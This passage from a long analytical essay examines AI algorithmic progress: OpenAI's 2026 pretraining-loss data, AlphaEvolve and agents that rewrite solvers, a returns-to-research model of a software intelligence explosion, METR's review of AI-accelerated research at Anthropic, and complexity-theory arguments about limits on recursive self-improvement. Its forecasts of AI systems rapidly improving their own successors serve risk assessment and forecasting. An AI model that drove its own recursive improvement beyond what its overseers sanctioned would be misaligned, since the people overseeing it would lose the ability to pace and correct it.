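However, this trend is smooth because the formula assumes the same percentage gain every year, so it would spread a sudden advance over the whole period. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. The difference matters because a method with a better exponent saves more computation in larger training runs.

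### Savings that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the trend. They ran ablations, training small models with one improvement removed at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Adding others from the research literature brought the total to less than 100-fold, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

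Much of the missing gain came from improvements that save a larger proportion of computation at larger scales. The main one was the switch from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. LSTMs process text one token at a time, while transformers let each token draw directly on all earlier ones. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the gap was about 77-fold. But changing the rule for adjusting the parameters, or replacing an older-style transformer with a modern one, appeared to save about the same proportion at every scale.

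Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to larger training runs and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Similarly, the number field sieve saved little computation when it first set a factoring record and far more as the numbers grew. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can therefore produce measured gains for years as companies buy more computing power. The efficiency curve for the largest models may look smooth even if only a few important ideas produced the gains.

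Whether the transformer was a jump depends on the earlier rate of progress. At 2.7-fold a year, a 77-fold saving equals 4.4 years of progress, but that rate includes the transformer's own contribution. If everything else improved efficiency by at most 100-fold over 11 years, the rate without the transformer was no more than 52% a year. The same saving then equals at least ten years of progress, enough for a moderate jump. However, the 77-fold figure compares LSTMs with modern transformers, so it includes some later refinements. The original transformer's saving was smaller and probably close to the threshold for a moderate jump.

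Better data has also made training more efficient. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. With 10^19 operations, a small run by current standards, better data increased efficiency 12-fold and better models increased it 3.7-fold. The collection from 2019 contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers were searching the whole web and training separate programs to pick out the pages that improve a model most.

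Together, the two gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 88% a year. This is slower than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the methods differ. Patel and Han compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. Some improvements to the models were valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

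For forecasts of a sudden gain without new hardware, the important number is the efficiency gain from new methods at a fixed amount of computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to show how a company could measure it. Suppose that a company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. The company then uses the new methods to train a smaller model with 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at fixed computation is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the two figures to be close when a company measures progress every few months, because its training runs don't grow much in between.

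### OpenAI's loss data

These estimates relied on public models, because the leading companies rarely published their own losses. On November 22, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported measurements for OpenAI's base models. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, hoped that AI developers would adopt loss as a shared measure and agree on safety limits based on it.

The data covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The table shows some of the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the equivalent average probability for the correct token.

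| Model or level | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss over time, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

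As Cotra and colleagues point out, a scaling law would normally predict the opposite, with loss falling more and more slowly if effective computation grows by a constant percentage each year. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and each tenfold increase in effective computation removes 29% of the gap above it, which is close to what the 2022 formula implies. From a loss of 0.90, the next tenfold increase reduces loss by about 0.12, and the one after that by about 0.08.

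The earlier line describes the period before 2026 poorly. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.09 in four years, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released a year or more later.

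OpenAI's models kept improving even while their pretraining loss stood still. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss helps forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining but doesn't reflect this later stage.

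The research group Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose by six points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. With reasoning models, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At the earlier rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken 3.7 years, but the models came out 11 months apart. This discontinuity of nearly three years doesn't show up at all in measurements of pretraining loss. However, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and didn't find one in a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

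In 2026 the two kinds of evidence diverged in the other direction. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers reported on December 5 that OpenAI's loss had broken its trend but two capability indexes had not. They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, a model with a better base might gain less from writing out long chains of reasoning. Until researchers settle this, a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvements is poor evidence that capabilities have accelerated similarly.

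### Why loss began falling faster

Some of the change could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI calls the test set small. The test set is also all code. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, their loss on this test could fall without a matching improvement on other text.

Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have a loss of 1.0 per token instead of 0.9. The change could therefore have hidden progress during the standstill after GPT-4. But it came in 2024, so it doesn't explain a decline that began in 2026.

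If the acceleration is real, AI systems may have caused it by helping OpenAI's researchers find better methods. The timing is consistent with this, since programming agents had become much more capable by early 2026. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of a recent speedup at Anthropic. If AI assistance did cause the acceleration at OpenAI, the faster decline could continue as AI systems improve.

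gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which gw calls common knowledge. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model with the code name Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could have applied its accumulated ideas and also used computing power that earlier runs had left idle. The largest training runs take an estimated three to four months, so there was time for another one before GPT-6.2. The writer isn't certain that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation to beat.

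The available numbers make this plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on computing grows threefold a year. If the company's pretraining runs had missed two years of that growth and two years of efficiency gains at 2.7-fold a year, the backlog would be worth about a 65-fold increase in effective computation. This is probably an overestimate, since not all of the spending goes to pretraining, but even a much smaller backlog could matter.

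The size of the increase that the data requires is harder to estimate, because nobody knows the floor. Nine months at the new rate would reduce loss from about 0.90 to 0.78. If each tenfold increase in effective computation again removes 29% of the gap between loss and the floor, this reduction requires a 2.6-fold increase with a floor of zero, 11-fold with a floor of 0.5, and 30-fold with a floor of 0.6. Ordinary growth in spending and efficiency would provide nearly fivefold in nine months. A release from the backlog could cover any remainder in all three cases, without an increase in the rate of discovery.

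Differences between companies are another reason to be cautious about crediting AI assistance with faster progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), by a pseudonymous writer, separates the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when programming agents were still too weak to explain it. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, which may therefore have been because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. This argument concerns overall capability, not pretraining loss, but it shows how easily people can mistake one company's late adoption of a method for an acceleration of the whole field.

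The backlog explanation also has a precedent in CPLEX's tenfold gain in 1998, which came when its developers implemented decades of published research in one release. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect a similar backlog if AI companies agree to limit pre-training loss. Researchers would keep finding improvements that they couldn't use, and a company that later abandoned the limit could quickly return close to the old trend.

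### A jump, a change of slope or catching up

OpenAI could distinguish between most of these explanations using records it presumably has. Raschka asks for the same graph with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Models from before and after February 2026 should lie on one curve if larger runs caused the decline, whereas the newer models should lie below the older models' curve if better methods caused it. Davidson's test, which trains a small model with the new methods and the old amount of computation, would measure the methods' contribution more directly.

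That test couldn't show whether the methods were new or had accumulated. To show this, OpenAI would have to publish when its researchers found each improvement and when a major model first used it. Many discoveries from 2024 and 2025 that were first used in a large training run in 2026 would indicate a backlog, while more discoveries, or more valuable ones, in 2026 itself would indicate faster research. Records of which discoveries depended on AI systems would then show how much AI assistance mattered.

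Data from other companies would help too. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, and it also falls over time. If AI assistance is the main cause, companies with equally capable assistants should speed up at about the same time, whereas if the cause is a backlog, the timing should depend on when each company paused and resumed larger runs. Measuring loss per character on several kinds of text would remove the tokenizer problem and show whether the gain extends beyond code.

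On present evidence, the decline in loss isn't a jump by AI Impacts' definition. Nine months at the new rate equals 5.3 years at the old one, which leaves a discontinuity of about four and a half years, spread over several models. If the new rate continued, loss would be ten years ahead of the old trend by about autumn 2027, but that lead could still build up over several models without a jump in any one of them. The calculation also depends on which earlier period sets the old trend. Almost any improvement would equal decades of progress at the rate of the standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI would still be behind the trend set by the fast drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

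Later models should make the pattern clearer. If OpenAI made a one-time gain, loss will resume falling at about 0.022 a year from its new, lower level. If it was catching up, the steep decline will last until it has used its old ideas and spare computing power, then return to the rate that current research and spending can support. If the slope has changed for good, loss will keep falling by around 0.156 a year until it nears the floor and progress slows.

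How soon a model reaches the loss range where Pachocki expects new abilities would be an early test of whether the change is lasting. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Reaching 0.69 quickly would fit either a lasting change or a large backlog, so forecasters would also need to know how much computation the model used. A long delay would count against a lasting change, unless OpenAI chose to hold back its training runs or 0.69 were close to the loss floor.

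## AI systems that write algorithms, and whether the gains compound

AI assistance may be one reason OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. If AI systems find better algorithms, and these lead to AI systems that find even better ones, the gains could compound. Whether they do depends on how much each improvement saves and how much harder it makes the next one to find.

### How AlphaEvolve works

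AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. The user describes the goal and supplies a starting program, typically a simple, unoptimized one, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). The user also provides the test, an evaluator that runs and scores each new program.

In the loop described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its collection, a language model changes them, and the evaluator scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores join the collection. The system also keeps programs that differ in features such as length, so that it doesn't spend the whole search on variations of one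 idea.

Google used this loop to improve job scheduling in its data centers. Each job needs processor cores and memory, so if the jobs on a machine use up its memory, no other job can use its idle cores. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that chooses a machine for each job, and its evaluator tested each version on a simulation of past workloads. In their 2025 paper on the system, Alexander Novikov and colleagues report that the winning rule, a few lines of code, recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.

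AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one part of the training software for Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%, because that part accounts for about a twentieth of the total.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in this case an AI system improved the training of its own successors. But at the 2.7-fold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, a 1% saving equals less than four days of progress. Google would need about 100 such savings a year, each on top of the last, to match that rate.

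The loop needs an evaluator, which limits what it can do without people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Mistakes in an evaluator also affect the result, because the loop keeps whatever scores well. If Google's simulation had ignored network traffic, the search could have favored rules that overload the network.

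### Rewriting whole solvers

Solvers suit this method because researchers already have thousands of test problems and can measure running time automatically. In *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025), a language model modified solver code by trial and error. It improved the average running time of Z3, a widely used solver, by 11%, with each unfinished run counted as twice the time limit.

SATLUTION, a system from Nvidia researchers, rewrites complete SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines in hundreds of files, whereas AlphaEvolve's programs were typically hundreds of lines long, according to *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025). SATLUTION's agents change the code, check that the solver still gives correct answers, and time it on many instances in parallel. They also revise the rules that guide their own work, but the language models behind them stay the same.

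The agents started from solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and used that year's instances as their benchmark. The resulting solvers outperformed the 2025 competition's winners on the 2025 instances, so the gains are less likely to come from tuning to familiar problems. They also beat the winners of both years on the 2024 instances.

Beating the next year's winners amounts to at least a year of ordinary progress in the competition, but far less than ten. The developers ran the comparison themselves, outside the competition. They credit SATLUTION's success to the SAT community's accumulated knowledge and open-source code. The agents started from three decades of human improvements, so the result doesn't show how well they would do without that work.

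Other teams have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source program that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. It also beats two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same computing budget. Companies without Google's resources can therefore use the method, which should make it harder for one developer to keep a lead through the search loop alone.

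For MILP, a system called EvoCut (2025) uses a language model to propose cutting planes for a particular type of problem. In a fixed time, these cuts reduced the gap between the best plan found and the proven limit on its value by 17% to 57%. EvoCut tests its cuts only on sample instances, so a cut could remove the best plan on a new instance. Gomory's cutting planes, by contrast, come with a proof that they never remove a valid whole-number plan. A company that needs a guaranteed optimum would first have to prove that EvoCut's cuts preserve the best plan.

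### OpenAI's October release

A search loop gets less feedback from mathematical proofs, because a nearly correct proof may be worthless. But a computer can check a finished Lean proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

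OpenAI said that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems*, 2026). The company also said that each result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at between $100 and $1,000 per result.

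That is the cost of a successful attempt and excludes failed ones. The table uses an assumed cost of $100 to $1,000 for every attempt, successful or not.

| Outcome | Number | Share of problems tried | Cost per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | $1,100–$11,000 |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% | $1,700–$17,000 |
| Result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% | $2,600–$26,000 |

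The real cost could be higher if the model spent longer on the problems it failed to solve. Leech and colleagues also note that by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems.

Even at the top of these ranges, a result costs much less than a year of a mathematician's salary. An earlier release, in August, included less information about failures. Willison (2026) understood that OpenAI had spent under $2,000 on each of ten solved problems, and complained that it hadn't said how many attempts had failed. But Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* gives $2,000 as the total for all ten.

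The October release suggests that mathematics had a large stock of undiscovered results within reach. The model's success on 9% of the problems resembles the tenfold gain in CPLEX in 1998, when developers collected decades of neglected gains at once. If the stock were fixed, the next search would find less. Repeating the same search on the other 91% will probably solve a much smaller share, because the model has already solved the problems that were easy for it.

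But the supply also grows as models improve, and progress continued in the weeks after the first sweep. One of the October results showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is part of what the Riemann hypothesis asserts. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI added its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26.

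People may have trouble using what the models find. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had understood almost none of the proofs. A complexity theorist who had worked on one of the problems for years found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. AI systems may not have this difficulty, so the next model could still use gains that people are slow to absorb.

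It is harder to estimate how many better training methods remain undiscovered. The October release includes several algorithms, among them a nearly linear-time method for pairing up as many points in a network as possible, but so far they have improved only asymptotic bounds. Researchers also have to train models to test a new training method, which takes computing power, because they can't verify the method with a proof checker.

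### A simple model of compounding

Economists often describe research with a formula that also works for algorithms. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate unless effort increases.

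Suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research workforce, and progress slows.

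With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly 1,000-fold gain, would take if the first took a year and β stayed at 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
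|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 122 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 3.6 | 0.16 | 1.2 years |

With r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall or some other limit must apply, but the formula doesn't predict when.

By the same formula, if one new algorithm made AI software ten times as efficient overnight, the growth rate afterwards would be 58% higher with r = 1.2 and 37% lower with r = 0.8. A jump therefore starts a lasting acceleration only if returns are already high enough. Otherwise, software keeps the tenfold gain but improves more slowly afterwards.

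### What is known about r

If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate, dividing its growth rate by the growth rate of research effort gives a quick estimate of r. According to Koch and colleagues, the efficiency of MILP solvers grew by 22% a year. If research effort on solvers grew by 10% a year over the same period, r is about 2.1. If it grew by 30% a year, r is about 0.76. The head count of researchers matters as much as the running times, and it is usually less reliable because it has to cover companies, universities and volunteers.

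In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI applied more careful statistical methods to several kinds of software. Their most precise estimate is about 0.8, for the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision is about 1.4. The central estimates for SAT solvers and linear programming are also above 1, but they are much less certain than the one for Stockfish. The Stockfish estimate, which has the best data, therefore suggests that progress would slow, while the estimate for computer vision, the field closest to modern AI, suggests that it would accelerate.

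*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the computer vision figure. Davidson and Houlden raised it because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. They lowered it because past progress also relied on increasing computing power for experiments, and because the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise faster in future. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

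Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly across this range on a log scale, which implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. But in the table, a 1,000-fold gain takes 122 years at one end of the range and 1.2 years at the other. So forecasters can't yet tell from estimates of r whether AI-driven research would accelerate, let alone how fast.

The need for experiments is a strong reason to doubt the higher values. AI researchers can multiply as software improves, but the number of chips doesn't grow with A. Suppose research effort equals the square root of the product of labor and computing power. If labor doubles and computing power stays the same, effort rises by only 41%. This assumption halves λ, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and progress accelerates only if r was above 2 before the adjustment. Davidson and Houlden's range already includes a correction of this kind, but raw estimates like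 the 1.4 for computer vision don't.

More efficient training partly makes up for the shortage. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a small model, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that size on the same chips. The extra experiments help less with methods that save the most at large scale, such as the transformer, because a company that ran only small experiments could underrate them.

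### The speedup at Anthropic

The first detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research in practice came in late 2026. METR staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, where they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

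The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyzes the data. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

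METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance, but thinks other factors influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Progress can accelerate this much without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's attribution of the speedup to AI therefore matters more for a forecast than the speedup itself.

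Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

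Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

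### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and larger training runs. If both normally contribute equally and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it normally contributes two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

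Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labor. AI would then have to multiply research labor by four to nine to make software improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power.

A constant multiple wouldn't be enough, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster. Cotra therefore puts the current speedup of labor at perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days of work per day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which lends the estimate some support, but self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually become 19% slower.

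Work that AI can't do could also cap the speedup. One commenter discussing a post by Kwa, who estimates the gain to Anthropic's researchers, considers a researcher who originally spent half their time coding. If each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over at least 90% of the work, including much of choosing and interpreting experiments.

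Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of doubled progress doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. Suppose AI tools had doubled the growth rate of software efficiency once and then stopped improving, while other research effort kept growing as before. With β = 1, the growth rate would return to normal as efficiency approached twice the level of the old trend. To find out whether r is above 1, forecasters would need to see the growth rate keep rising without faster growth in chips or staff.

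### How much research agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long each task would take a person.

| Task length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
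| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but the agents are far from doing research alone. If a project has ten tasks in a row and an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each one, it finishes the project without help about once in 2,400 attempts. People therefore have to notice and correct failures.

Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If every project needs some of the tasks that agents still fail at, further improvement in monitoring will do little to speed up the whole process.

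OpenAI also left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. In August, its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents. The agents have also become expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers run up to $23,000 worth of agent use a day.

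Some forecasts of rapid automation already conflict with OpenAI's data. Forecasters often use a model's task horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

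Naam concludes that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks. That would also weaken Cotra's calculation, which converts a speedup measured mostly on well-specified tasks into a speedup of all research labor. But a short horizon doesn't rule out a large gain. A researcher who supervises many agents can discard most of their failures and keep the successes, as AlphaEvolve does, if checking a result is much faster than producing it.

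## Whether complexity theory limits recursive improvement

Estimates of the returns to research do not settle whether AI-driven progress would speed up or slow down. Complexity theory might provide an answer without any measurements. If designing a better AI is a hard search problem in the technical sense, each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last that no intelligence explosion would follow.

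### The argument for a limit

A careful version of the argument has three premises:

1. Designing a more capable AI means searching through possible designs.
2. The work this search takes grows faster than the capability of the AI it produces.
3. An AI's capacity for such work grows only in proportion to its capability.

If all three are true, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last.

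Ramez Naam made a similar argument in two posts that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam compared designing minds to computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods in that field take time that grows as the square of the problem's size. Naam wrote that if designing minds scales the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

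The 70% can't be literally right because, as Gwern points out, the AI could copy itself and get 100% with almost no effort. Naam's second post has a better version, which defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that a mind at level 1 can create one at level 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, graphed what happens next under different assumptions. Growth ran away if difficulty rose in proportion to the level, but leveled off in all the other cases.

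This result follows if each AI has the same amount of time and designs its successor from scratch. The table compares that case with one in which each AI builds on the work already done. In both cases, the mind at level 1 reaches level 2 in the first period.

| Work needed to reach level L | From scratch: level after four periods | From scratch: upper limit | Building on earlier work: level after four periods | Building on earlier work: later growth |
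|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to L | 16 | None | 54 | Exponential |
| Proportional to L² | 3.7 | 4 | 6.8 | About two levels per period |
| Proportional to L³ | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | Ever slower, but without limit |

AI developers keep their earlier code, data and ideas, so it is more realistic to assume that they build on earlier work. Under that assumption, progress never stops, even if difficulty grows as the cube. But Naam's main point still holds, because in the second and third rows each doubling takes longer than the last.

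The important quantity is the power of L. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress, a power of 2 is equivalent to returns to research of r = 0.5, and a power of 3 to r = 0.33. Epoch AI's estimates of r, 0.8 for Stockfish and 1.4 for computer vision, correspond to powers of about 1.25 and 0.7. Difficulty in these two fields has therefore risen much more slowly than the square of L, which Naam chose by analogy with chemistry. No theorem gives the power for AI research.

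An essay from the venture capital firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues for limits more directly. It points out that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas results about hardness apply to every program, however clever. It argues that hard problems are common enough that they would probably constrain a superintelligent AI, just as they constrain people. The essay also proposes using hard problems to constrain AI deliberately, as cryptographers do when they make an attacker solve one.

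The essay doesn't show that AI design is one of the hard problems, and most of the limits it relies on are conjectures. It acknowledges that nobody has proved that P differs from NP, but treats this as a tiny loophole. Two years ago, most theorists would have said something similar about the exponential time hypothesis. The essay also says that serious people are mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete, but AI companies have since found weaknesses in some encryption now in use.

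### Typical cases and approximate answers

Gwern disputes nearly every step of the argument, replying first that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, while an AI only has to solve the instances it meets, which may have structure that makes them easy. Training a neural network is NP-complete in the worst case, yet developers do it every day. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that people who work on computationally hard problems will always have work. Gwern replies that Myhrvold's own examples of AI success, chess and Go, are hard in this sense. AI has since also succeeded in mathematics, which Myhrvold expected to stay out of reach.

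This reply refutes any argument that infers a limit on AI from NP-hardness alone. But it doesn't show that the search for better AI designs is easy. Nobody has a collection of typical instances of that problem, so researchers can't test how hard it is in practice, as they can with SAT.

The second reply is that a good answer often suffices. Gwern's example is a traveling salesman tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Similarly, a company that wants a better AI doesn't need the best possible one.

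But approximation can also be hard, and in October 2026 OpenAI proved a famous conjecture about this. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, if the variables run from 0 to 100, a constraint might require y to be 7 more than x, wrapping around to 0 after 100. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, a program can find it quickly by guessing the value of one variable in each connected group and following the constraints to the others. This takes at most 101 guesses per group.

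That method fails if even a few constraints have to be broken, because the program can't identify which ones to ignore. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard if the variables can take enough different values. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question of the field. OpenAI's proof comes with a Lean certificate.

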